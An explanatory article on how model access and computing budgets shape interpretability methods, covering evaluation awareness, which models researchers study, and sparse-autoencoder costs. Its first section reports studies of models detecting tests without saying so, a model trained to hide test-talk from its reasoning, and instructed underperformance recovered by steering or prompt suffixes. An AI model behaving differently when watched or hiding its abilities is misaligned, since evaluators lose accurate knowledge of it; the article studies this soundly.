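# How access to model weights and computing budgets shape interpretability methods

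## What does each kind of access let a researcher do to a model?

Interpretability research tries to explain why an AI model behaves as it does. Its methods range from asking a chatbot questions to editing single numbers inside a network, and each requires a certain kind of access to the model. Someone using a public chat window can read the model's replies. The company that trained the model can also read every number it computes, reload any version saved during training, and search the training data. Several kinds of access fall between these two.

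The question of whether a model suspects it is being tested can illustrate each kind of access. Developers test models before release to learn how they will behave in use, and the results mislead if a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from ordinary use "evaluation awareness". Here, "suspects" means that the model has an internal state that tracks this difference and can affect what it writes.

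### What a transformer computes

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. In practice, the model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. To generate text, a program randomly picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

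Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. In each layer, attention heads first copy information from one token's stream to another's, and then a small network called a multi-layer perceptron processes each stream separately and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the sum of all the results gives the probability that each token comes next.

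Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they stay the same for every input. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Activations are the numbers the model computes for one particular input, including the residual stream. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide, so a prompt of a thousand tokens produces about 655 million numbers in the residual stream alone.

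A gradient measures how much one quantity would change if another changed slightly. During training, a program scores how badly the model predicted the next token, computes the gradient of that score for every weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the score. A researcher can also take gradients of other quantities, for instance to see which activations most affect the probability of one word.

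### Three families of method

To probe a model, a researcher first chooses a property, then collects the model's activations on inputs that have it and inputs that lack it. They train a small classifier, the probe, to tell the two sets of activations apart, and can then run it on new inputs.

In dictionary learning, the researcher doesn't choose a property to look for in advance. They run the model over a large body of text and store the activations, a step called activation harvesting. They then train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers call these directions features, and then name each one based on the passages that activate it.

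In output-only methods, the researcher varies the prompt, samples many replies, asks the model about itself, or has a second model grade its replies. These methods don't read or change the model's internals. Token probabilities also count as output if the developer supplies them.

### From text to probabilities

| Access | What it adds | Methods that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Text output | Sending prompts, sampling replies | Questioning, benchmarks, grading written reasoning |
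| Token probabilities | Measuring how likely a given continuation is | Confidence estimates, likelihood scoring |
| Fine-tuning interface | Further training, with the internals hidden | Teaching a model to signal a state, drawing out dormant abilities |
| Reading activations | Recording the vectors behind any reply | Probes, dictionary learning |
| Changing activations, taking gradients | Intervening mid-computation, measuring sensitivity | Steering, ablation, patching, attribution |
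| Full weights | Keeping, copying and editing the model | Weight editing, studies across many models |
| Checkpoints and training data | Examining how the model came to be | Tracing a behaviour to a training stage or dataset |

These kinds of access are only loosely ordered. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) point out that a researcher could delete an activation and watch the effect without seeing its value. Their list of access types is more detailed than this one.

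With text alone, or black-box access, a researcher can ask the model, "Does this look like a test?" But Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that mentioning tests may produce the awareness the researcher wants to measure. Asking after the model has answered can't affect that answer, but it shows only what the model can work out when prompted. The researcher can instead wait for the model to bring up testing on its own. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can flag any mention of a test.

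How often a model identifies a test when asked and how often it mentions one unprompted can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) relays figures from the UK government's AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified test settings 12.5% of the time and the newer Opus 4.6 45.5%, but unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. The text alone doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 noticed fewer tests while answering or noticed them and wrote nothing about it.

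Token probabilities let a researcher measure how likely a model is to make a remark, even if the remark never appears in a sampled reply. A remark with a 1% chance of appearing will be missing from most samples, but the researcher can still read its probability directly. In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri inserts the sentence "The user might be testing" at each sentence break in the model's reasoning and multiplies together the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. Such scores are usually judged by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, this method reached 0.79 with one sampled reply, while a judge reading the text levelled off at 0.75 even with a hundred.

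The method depends on the model having some tendency to write such sentences, as Aranguri acknowledges. It also requires the probabilities of words the researcher chooses. Some APIs, the interfaces through which outsiders send requests to a hosted model, return probabilities only for the tokens the model produced, so "access to probabilities" does not always include what the method needs. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, know of no closed model that has offered probabilities for user-selected tokens since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1.

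### Training a model without seeing inside it

A fine-tuning interface accepts training examples, adjusts the weights on the developer's machines and lets the researcher query the resulting model. Donnelly and colleagues used further training to get a model to signal when it believes it is being evaluated. With another model's help, they wrote some 164,000 documents about a fictional family of models that print the sign § whenever they hold that belief, and trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on the documents. A second round of training taught it to keep talk of tests out of its reasoning while still printing the sign. They used downloaded weights, but the training does not require access to the model's internals, so an interface offering the same kinds of training could in principle support it.

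Once told that it belonged to the fictional family, the altered model printed the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on 14.8% of real user conversations. When the instructions stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, the rate dropped below 1% on every dataset tested this way. So the sign tracks something like a belief about testing, but only part of it. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the original model mentioned a possible test of its intentions in 14% of cases, while the altered one printed the sign in only 5%. It had learned to respond to exam-like formats and mostly not to suspicious requests. Another problem is that fine-tuning produces a different model from the one the researcher set out to study.

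### Reading and changing activations

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair began "You are talking to a real user" and the other began "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and a new prompt's score is its position along that direction. At the best layer, the score separated benchmark prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six open-weight models they examined.

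The probe hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did better. The models could be detecting tests without mentioning them, or the probe could equally have picked up the style of benchmark questions. The usual labels can't distinguish between these explanations because they record where a prompt came from, not how the model interpreted it.

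Donnelly and colleagues built their altered model to supply the missing label. They tried ten probes, built on the original model, to predict from activations whether the sign would appear later. The best probe reached a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets and did no better than chance on two of them. The result comes from one model and one training recipe, but it suggests that white-box access, meaning access to the internals, may not be enough to settle the matter.

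Developers can read the internal states of their own closed models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method in which one copy of Claude learns to put an activation into words and another learns to rebuild the activation from that description. A closer match to the original activation means a better description. For 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Anthropic warns that the descriptions sometimes contain invented details. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model whose internal states outsiders can read, so an outside group could not check the 26% figure without the company's help.

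A probe can show only that information is present. To find out whether the model uses that information, the researcher has to change the model's activations. Ablation sets an activation to zero or to its average. Patching copies an activation from one input into the model's run on another. Steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model generates text. When Heidari and colleagues steered models toward the "evaluator" end of their direction, the judge's score for mentions of testing rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 3. When the steering was too strong, the models returned empty or garbled text.

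Nguyen and colleagues tested whether steering could undo the effect of an instruction to underperform. The instruction cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, and steering with SAE features recovered at most 25%. Adding a suffix about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. Donnelly and colleagues likewise found that a line of instructions changed their model's behaviour more than steering did. Deeper access allows more operations, but a simpler one from further up the table may still work better.

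Researchers can use gradients to attack a model or to interpret its activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists attacks in which a program follows gradients to an input that makes the model fail. The Jacobian lens, another method Donnelly and colleagues tried, averages gradients over many inputs to estimate how a mid-network activation will shift the final token scores, which lets a researcher read the activation as a list of words. Its best version scored a median of 0.717, slightly above the probes, but did no better than chance on one of the four datasets.

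### Weights, checkpoints and data

A remote service that ran any computation a researcher requested would allow everything described so far. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. In their comparison of auditing techniques, holding the weights adds only the ability to copy them.

A downloaded copy of a model stays the same and remains available after the developer retires the model. Researchers don't need approval for each experiment, and they can compare as many models as they can run. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues probed 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion weights and found that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size. Researchers who hold the weights can also change them directly. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Tice and others in which adding random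 noise to the weights exposed abilities that models had been hiding.

Weights are the end state of training. To study how a model reached that state, a researcher needs the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The Allen Institute for AI releases both for its OLMo models. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave the same 444 adversarial prompts to successive checkpoints. At the end of pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token, about 1.2% of the reasoning texts mentioned a test. Training on example answers raised the rate sharply, training on pairs of better and worse answers lowered it, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, raised it again by about half on average.

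The training data offer a possible explanation. On the 6,735 prompts that the two middle stages share, 21% of the example answers mentioned a test, compared with 8% of the preferred answers in the pairs. Researchers can't make the same check for reinforcement learning, because the institute has not released the text that the model generated during that stage. Open data also let outsiders fill gaps in the record. *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, from the account cbai-eval-awareness, is a set of checkpoints from a rerun of the first 100 steps of training on example answers.

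### Permission and means

A researcher may lack permission to access the part of the model that a method needs, or may have permission but lack the chips, storage, money for API calls, or engineering skill to carry out the method.

Anyone can download published weights, but researchers still need the hardware to run them. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone. Smaller models are feasible on modest budgets, and Nguyen and colleagues did all their work on a 70-billion-weight model in about 40 hours on a rented chip. Heidari and colleagues had the access to steer all six of their models but steered only four, citing computational constraints. Budgets can also limit research that uses only a model's text output. A doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that API experiments get expensive once the results have to be statistically significant.

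A well-funded outside laboratory has the opposite problem, because it cannot buy access to Claude's activations. Anthropic has permission and a great deal of computing power, but even its own use is limited by computation. Its method generates hundreds of tokens to describe each activation, which Anthropic says makes it impractical for every token of a long transcript. A controlled interface to a closed model addresses the lack of permission, while the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US service that Michaelov and colleagues describe, addresses the lack of computing power by running open-weight models and giving researchers free access to their internals.

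### Invention, scaling and adoption

Access and money can "shape" interpretability by affecting the invention, scaling or adoption of its methods. Invention means describing a method for the first time and showing that it works on some model, however small. Scaling means getting it to work on large models, and adoption means its spread into common practice.

In work on test awareness, Heidari and colleagues used 16 prompt pairs from an earlier study by Hua and others, and Donnelly and colleagues tested directions from the same source. They may have adopted this material simply because 16 short prompts are easy to reuse. Anthropic first ran its natural language autoencoders on its own large closed models, then released code and trained versions for several open ones, so the method can spread to researchers without access to those closed models.

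Claims about adoption, scaling and invention need different evidence. A count of papers that use probes measures adoption, and the cost of collecting activations bears on scaling. A claim about invention has to rest on the first demonstrations of methods, and on the model access and budgets the researchers had at the time. Ideas that researchers dropped for lack of access would also count, but few are recorded. Bucknall and Trager came close to finding some when seven of the 12 researchers they interviewed, all based mainly at universities, told them that access can decide whether a project goes ahead. But an abandoned project may only have been a plan to apply a known technique to a better model.

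## Which models do interpretability researchers study?

Interpretability researchers mostly study models whose weights anyone can download, and they often choose small ones. The evidence comes from counts of published papers, which measure how widely researchers use these models.

### Capability and size

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, compared the models that researchers study with the strongest ones available at the time. They started with the 411 works that Ferrando and others cite in a 2024 survey of interpretability. They removed surveys, papers without experiments, papers from before 2019, and papers that studied only closed models, custom-built models or models that are not transformers. For each of the remaining 184 papers, they looked up the largest open-weight model's score on the MMLU exam, where random guessing scores 25%.

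In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, even the largest model studied scored under 40%. Stronger open models existed by then. Meta released its first Llama models in February 2023 and Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024.

Outsiders don't study the internals of GPT-4 because they lack its weights, but that doesn't explain why a researcher who could download a strong model works on a weak one. Before 2023, the reason was that hardly any strong open models existed, but most researchers in the sample stayed with weak models after that changed. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues infer that "engineering and infrastructural barriers" may also be holding them back. A laboratory with high-end chips can study models of up to about 70 billion weights. A model of 530 billion needs about a terabyte of memory, so it has to run on several machines, and the code that reads and changes activations has to work with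 the code that splits up the model. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes interpretability methods as "largely incompatible" with realistic multi-chip use of models above 10 billion weights. Both papers also present software meant to solve the problem, so their authors had a reason to stress it.

The inference is plausible, but the survey can't establish it. Research takes months, so work on some 2023 papers must have begun before the first Llama models came out. A survey of techniques also tends to cite the papers that introduced them, and those papers may use smaller models than later applications do. Some older models, mainly relatives of Google's BERT, had no MMLU score, so the researchers gave them the score of a model of similar size.

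The same survey compares the median sizes of the open models released and the models studied each year. The median released model was 2.7 times larger in both 2019 and 2020, 10.8 times in 2021, 67.7 times in 2022, 4.8 times in 2023 and 10.3 times in 2024. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this a growing disparity. There is a gap every year, but it peaked in 2022 and then fell sharply, so the six yearly figures don't show a steady trend.

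### Findings that rest on changing the model

*Modelpedia* (2026) is a catalogue of published findings about AI models. Its developers took the papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, scored them by the keywords in their abstracts and reviews, and kept 972, roughly the top 15%. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, then read these papers, extracted 1,026 findings, and labelled each finding with one of three types of evidence.

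| Type of evidence | What the researcher did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Described a pattern without measuring it against a reference | In one case, an explanation method linked the caption word "doll" to a patch of the image reading "dollar" |
| Correlational | Compared a measurement across models, layers, sizes or conditions, changing nothing inside the model | GPT-4, grading pairs of answers, favoured style over accuracy, as human raters did |
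| Interventional | Changed something inside the model and got a significantly different output | Steering along a direction in the residual stream |

The catalogue contains almost no interventional findings about closed models. This is largely true by definition, since changing a model's internals requires its weights or at least a fine-tuning interface. The catalogue also excludes claims about models that the researchers trained themselves, so it could not have included Anthropic's experiments on Claude.

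Most findings about open models are also correlational, even though researchers had the access they needed to intervene. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) found a similar pattern in a narrower field. They reviewed 337 papers, up to July 2025, on syntactic knowledge in transformers. Only 19% used interventional methods, although 58% of the results concerned BERT and its variants, which are free to download and small enough to run on modest hardware. Lack of access or computing power therefore can't be the main reason interventions are rare in this field.

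Modelpedia's labels also understate what researchers can learn from outside a model. Modelpedia classes controlled experiments on prompts as correlational because they change nothing inside the model. But these experiments can show cause and effect. For example, Nguyen and colleagues recovered most of their model's hidden accuracy by adding a suffix to the prompt. Their experiment shows that the suffix caused the recovery, though not how.

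The keyword score used to select papers added points for terms such as "activation patching" and subtracted points for phrases such as "we propose", so it favoured papers that analyse existing models over those that introduce a method. About 45% of the selected papers yielded no finding. The developers checked the rest with another language model, Claude Opus 5, which confirmed every finding but disagreed about the key measurement in around a fifth of them.

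### Counts that reach 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have repeated the NNsight survey for interpretability papers from 2025 and 2026. The nearest substitutes cover natural language processing (NLP), the wider field of research on how computers process text.

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, used a language model to list every model that researchers ran in 74,029 NLP papers between 2018 and June 2026. A manual check of 100 papers found the list 94.6% accurate. Since 2023, 53.6% of papers have used at least one open-weight large language model and 47.8% a closed one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Where a paper gave the size of an open model, the median was 8 billion weights, and models of 7 or 8 billion made up 44% of the total. The preference for small models therefore extends beyond interpretability, since many of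 these researchers only prompted their models and didn't need to examine their internals.

Small models have also improved. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, scores far above 40% on MMLU, so a repeat of the NNsight survey would probably find fewer papers studying models below 40%, even if researchers had not moved to larger models. Because the best models keep improving too, a fixed score is a poor measure of the gap between them and the models researchers study.

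Use of larger models is still spread less evenly across institutions. Dong and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when every institution has an equal share of the use and approaches 1 when one institution has all of it. In 2026 the index was 0.90 for open models with more than 70 billion weights and 0.82 to 0.83 for those with up to 10 billion. This may be because only richer institutions can run the large models, but the index can't show the cause.

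The hardware researchers report gives some idea of what they could run. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected data on the graphics chips (GPUs) reported in 13,921 papers from three NLP conferences. Among the 2025 papers that gave a number, 35.9% used one or two chips and 11.7% used nine or more. The median set-up that year had a peak speed of 1,248 trillion operations per second, equal to four of Nvidia's A100 chips. A 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), also found that a typical respondent could use about four chips at a time and that 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

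Four 80-gigabyte A100s have 320 gigabytes of memory in total, which is enough for a 70-billion-weight model (140 gigabytes) but far too little for Llama 3.1 405B. Memory therefore explains why few academics study the largest open models, but not why the typical choice is 8 billion weights when the typical set-up could hold a model several times larger. The comparison is rough, because only 38.5% of the papers gave both the type and the number of chips, and researchers with little hardware may be less likely to report it. An experiment may also need much more memory than the weights do, especially if it uses gradients, and it may need thousands of runs.

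### Reasons for choosing a small model

Neither the NNsight survey nor Modelpedia records why researchers chose their models. Papers often omit the reasons too. Michaelov and colleagues note that the choice between closed and open models is "often left unexamined and undocumented". Some researchers, however, describe their set-ups in enough detail to show what they gained from using a small model.

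Small models take less computing power to study. Researchers who work on them often look for circuits, which are sets of attention heads and other components that together carry out one task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that tracing a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million weights, took 5 to 10 seconds per prompt on ordinary processors. In Gemma-2 2B, a Google model about 21 times larger, it took about a minute per prompt on an A100 GPU. At those speeds, 3,000 prompts would take about four to eight hours on GPT-2 small and about 50 hours on Gemma-2 2B.

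Researchers can also search small models exhaustively, which gives exact answers. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) could therefore test every head and pair, and showed that the smallest set of heads that met its threshold for explaining a behaviour had three. Llama 3.3 70B has 5,120 heads, which form about 13 million pairs, and each run takes hundreds of times more compute. A larger budget would help, but the number of combinations grows so quickly that an exhaustive search soon becomes impractical for anyone.

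Researchers can also compare many versions of the same small model. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) used the Pythia models, whose developers released nine copies of each of several small sizes. The copies differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Trott ran four sizes at 16 points in training, a total of 576 versions, on a laptop. In nearly every case, heads that attend to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, but their position in the network varied more. A researcher with one copy of a large model could not tell which of its properties were accidents of training. Outsiders may lack the computing power to repeat this comparison on a large model, and they would seldom find nine copies to download, because developers rarely train a large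 model that many times.

Researchers who want to test a new method need a model for which they already know the right answer. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuit-finding methods on GPT-2 small and a four-layer model, for which earlier work supplies reference circuits, and on tiny transformers built to carry out a known computation. The need for known answers favours models that other people have already studied, and so does the need for tools. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used Gemma-3-27B, a fairly large model, partly because sparse autoencoders and feature labels for it were already public.

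Sometimes a weak model suits the question better. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) studies whether models learn real languages more easily than impossible ones, which are artificial languages that break the rules of human language. It compares GPT-2 small to the white mice of biology and argues that a far stronger model might memorise the impossible languages. That would hide any preference, so more computing power would not change the choice of model.

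A paper on GPT-2 small may therefore come from a group that couldn't afford to study a larger model or from one that wanted an exact search, and counting papers doesn't distinguish the two. Comparing which models well-funded and poorly funded groups choose for the same question would help to separate these reasons. The counts don't rule out the engineering explanation, but they can't show how much of the gap it accounts for.

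### Do findings carry over to larger models?

A preference for small models matters less if what researchers learn from them also holds for large ones. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) accept small models as controlled testbeds but warn that the results may not transfer to realistic settings. Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *The Case for Model Science*. They argue for studying single models in depth, just as neurologists learned about memory by studying one patient with brain damage. Their example is induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. They hold that these heads remain relevant to understanding GPT-4, but only OpenAI can look inside GPT-4 to check. Trott points out that researchers have not agreed on what a representative sample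 of language models would be.

Researchers also disagree about whether large models are harder to interpret. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) predicts that they are, because more components can interact and each output depends on more heads. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) tested this on three types of circuit in six models and found that difficulty did not rise steadily with size and depended more on the design of the attention heads. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share part of their computation to save memory, one or two heads produced most of the behaviour, and removing them stopped it cleanly. In models of similar size whose heads share nothing, many heads contributed and the behaviour was harder to disrupt. Six models are a small sample, but some circuits may be harder to isolate in the field's standard test models, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, which lack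 grouped-query attention, than in larger, more recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, which use it.

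## What does dictionary learning cost, and how has the cost changed it?

A researcher can trace a circuit in a small model within seconds on an ordinary processor, but dictionary learning usually takes far more computing power. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) write that the high cost of training a full set of dictionaries limits research outside industry. At Google DeepMind, they trained more than 400 dictionaries on Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models and published enough detail about their chips, disks and training text to show what makes the training expensive.

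### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each activation from a few features. Call the activation x, a list of d numbers, and let the dictionary hold m features. The SAE gives every feature a score and then adds up the directions of the features with scores above zero:

f = σ(Vx + b)

x̂ = Wf + c

The SAE learns the matrices V and W and the vectors b and c. The function σ sets most of the m raw scores in Vx + b to zero, which leaves the sparse list f. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of a few directions plus the constant c.

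A dictionary normally has many more features than the activation has dimensions. This makes sense if models use superposition, which means representing more concepts than there are dimensions by giving each concept a direction almost at right angles to the others. The directions then interfere only slightly, as long as few concepts are active at once.

Training adjusts the SAE to make this loss as small as possible:

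L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. S(f) is a penalty for using features, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Early SAEs, including those in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), used the sum of the scores, known as the L1 penalty. Training could lower that sum without using fewer features, by shrinking the scores and lengthening the directions to match. Cunningham and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every direction at 1.

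The L1 penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the scores of active features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) believe this shrinkage significantly harmed the dictionaries they trained at Anthropic for *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Newer designs avoid it. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest scores, sets the rest to zero and needs no sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU SAE, the type used in Gemma Scope, zeroes every score below a learned threshold, and its penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their scores.

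The choice of penalty also affects how much compute a researcher needs. A researcher who picks λ doesn't know in advance how many features will be active on a typical token, so they may have to train several dictionaries to get the sparsity they want. With TopK, they set that number directly by choosing K. DeepMind trained about five versions of each Gemma Scope dictionary at different levels of sparsity, more than 2,000 SAEs in all, and released them so that users could choose.

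### Operations and bytes

The computing resources needed to learn a dictionary depend on the number of tokens T, the width d of the activations, the number of features m, and the number N of model weights active on each token. In most models N is the total number of weights, but it is smaller in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks.

Harvesting activations from T tokens takes about 2NT operations, because each of the N active weights takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The SAE's two large matrices contain 2dm weights, so running it takes 4dm operations per token. Computing the gradients takes about twice that, so training takes about 12dmT operations in total. Storing the activations takes dT times the number of bytes per value.

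For Gemma 2 9B, d is 3,584. DeepMind trained most of its dictionaries on 8 billion tokens and stored each number in 4 bytes.

| Step | Formula | One location in Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Harvesting | 2NT operations | 1.4×10²⁰ operations |
| Training 16,384 features | 12dmT operations | 5.6×10¹⁸ operations |
| Storing the activations | dT × bytes per number | 115 terabytes, or about 100 TiB |

On these figures, running the model takes about 25 times as much compute as training the dictionary. DeepMind used only 4 billion tokens for its 16,384-feature dictionaries, which halves both amounts and leaves the ratio unchanged. The compute for running the model is the same however large the dictionary is, while the compute for training grows with m, the number of features. The two are equal when m is N/6d, or about 420,000 features. With a million features, training takes about two and a half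 times as much compute as running the model.

When Lieberum and colleagues trained a 131,072-feature dictionary on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, they could process 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. At that rate, processing 8 billion tokens takes about a day.

Training takes a larger share of the compute when many dictionaries use the same collected activations. A single pass through Gemma 2 9B produces the activations of all 42 layers, and DeepMind recorded them at three locations per layer: the attention output, the output of the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) and the residual stream. Training even a 16,384-feature dictionary at each of the 126 locations takes about five times as much compute as collecting the activations once for all of them.

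The formulas roughly match DeepMind's own total. Applying 12dmT to every dictionary in Gemma Scope, at five levels of sparsity each, gives about 6×10²² operations, and harvesting the activations adds less than 2%. Lieberum and colleagues report using over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3.1×10²³ operations, so 20% is also about 6×10²². Most of the computing therefore goes to running the model when a researcher wants one small dictionary, and to training the dictionaries when a company wants them for every layer.

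### From one GPU to 110 petabytes

Cunningham and colleagues worked with Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two very small open models. They collected between 5 million and 50 million activations per dictionary, and a training run took less than an hour on one A40 GPU. At 4 bytes per number, 50 million activations from the smaller model fill about 100 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop's drive. Their claim that the approach used "orders of magnitude less compute" than training the models was fair. But the dictionaries lost information. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

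Templeton and colleagues moved to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model, and trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They trained only on the residual stream at the middle layer. They chose the residual stream partly because it is narrower than the MLP layer and so takes less compute to work with, and they expected the middle layer to contain abstract features.

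The researchers ran many smaller experiments and extrapolated from them to decide how to divide their compute budget between features and training steps. The loss fell roughly as a power law with more compute, and the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. But many of the added features were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary, with 34 million features, therefore had about 12 million working features. It was 32 times the size of the smallest dictionary but had only 11 times as many working features.

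Even so, Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. They estimated that finding all of them, in all layers, would take much more computing power than training the model had. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, but Gemma 2 9B can serve as an example. Training a 34-million-feature dictionary at each of its 126 locations, on 8 billion tokens, would take about 1.5×10²⁴ operations, over three times as many as training the model itself. Google trained the model on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.3×10²³ operations at the usual six per weight per token.

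Researchers want large dictionaries because small ones merge concepts. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of two sizes on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A larger dictionary had a feature that responded only to Brexit, while the closest match in the smaller ones was a general feature for historical movements. Learning rare concepts also requires more text. A concept that comes up once in a million tokens appears about 50 times in Cunningham and colleagues' largest sample and about 8,000 times in 8 billion tokens.

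OpenAI trained similarly large dictionaries on its own closed models. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using 136 billion tokens, 17 times as many as most of the Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on.

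DeepMind used its budget to cover more of each model. The first Gemma Scope stored about 20 PiB (22.5 petabytes) of activations. Its successor covers the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion SAE parameters, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) give the technical details in the *Gemma Scope 2* paper.

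| Work | Models | Coverage | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M and 410M | Single layers | Up to a few thousand |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle layer | 1 million to 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | One late layer | 128,000 to 16 million |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | Every layer of the two smaller models | 16,384 to 1 million |
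| He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer | 32,768 and 131,072 |
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | GPT-4o | Middle layer | 2.1 million |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Every layer | 16,000 to 1 million |

The largest dictionaries each cover one layer of a closed model, while the sets that cover every layer use smaller open models and mostly smaller dictionaries. No project in the table has trained tens of millions of features on every layer of a large model, which Templeton and colleagues thought was roughly the minimum for a full account.

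The cost model also leaves out the work of naming features. Cunningham and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few passages in which a feature was active and asked it for a description. They then had GPT-3.5 use that description to predict the feature's activity on other passages, and scored the description by how well the predictions matched its actual activity. They used the weaker GPT-3.5 for this step because it requires token probabilities, which OpenAI's API did not return for GPT-4. Limited access to a second model therefore affected how they judged their results, even though they had full access to the model they were studying. To keep the work manageable, researchers often score only a sample of features. Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 for each method they compared, and He and colleagues scored 128 from each of six dictionaries.

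### Storing activations or recomputing them

A research group can save a language model's activations to disk or regenerate them each time it trains a dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They wanted to be able to retrain dictionaries at any time and try different levels of sparsity without fixing every setting beforehand. Without stored activations, each new attempt would have required running the language model again, which costs far more than training a small dictionary. They note that generating activations during training becomes more attractive if a group knows all its settings in advance, since one run of the model can then supply every dictionary at once.

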